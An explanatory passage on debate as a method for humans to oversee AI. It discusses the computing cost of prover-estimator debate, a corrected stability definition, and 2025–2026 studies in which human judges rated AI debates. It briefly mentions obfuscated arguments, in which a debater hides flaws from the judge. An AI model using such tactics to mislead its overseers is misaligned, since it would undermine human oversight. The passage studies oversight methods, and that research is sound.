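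An argument with many independent pieces of evidence is more likely to be stable, but Bob has to consider every combination of them. The bound on his computing power includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims per round. This factor is 64 for two sub-claims and about 69 billion for 12. Using fewer sub-claims per round reduces it, but the argument then needs more rounds, and the guaranteed reward shrinks with each one.

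The July 2026 version of the paper reports an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint and changes the definition of stability. The preprint defined stability using the probability of each sub-claim given the others, while the corrected version uses the probability of each sub-claim alone.

### Tests with human judges

A brief search found no tests of prover-estimator debate with human judges from 2025 or 2026, and no new tests of obfuscated arguments on people. Recent studies have used human judges in a simpler kind of debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), for example, people judged whole claims about COVID-19 as true or false from the debaters' arguments, without seeing the sources.

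*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with 507 people across five conditions. The debates were about questions on little-known developments in science and technology, such as whether there are safety concerns about mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and each side had three turns of up to 100 words. Participants chose between two statements before and after reading.

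In the basic debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer and participants could question it, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate did better in this comparison, but partly because the debate group started lower. After the debate, participants gave 53 correct answers out of 92, which is not clearly better than guessing and is far below the 90% OpenAI's team wanted.

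These participants read the full exchange and judged it as a whole. The debaters never had to narrow their dispute to one sub-claim, so the result doesn't show whether a person's ruling on a single step can settle a longer argument.
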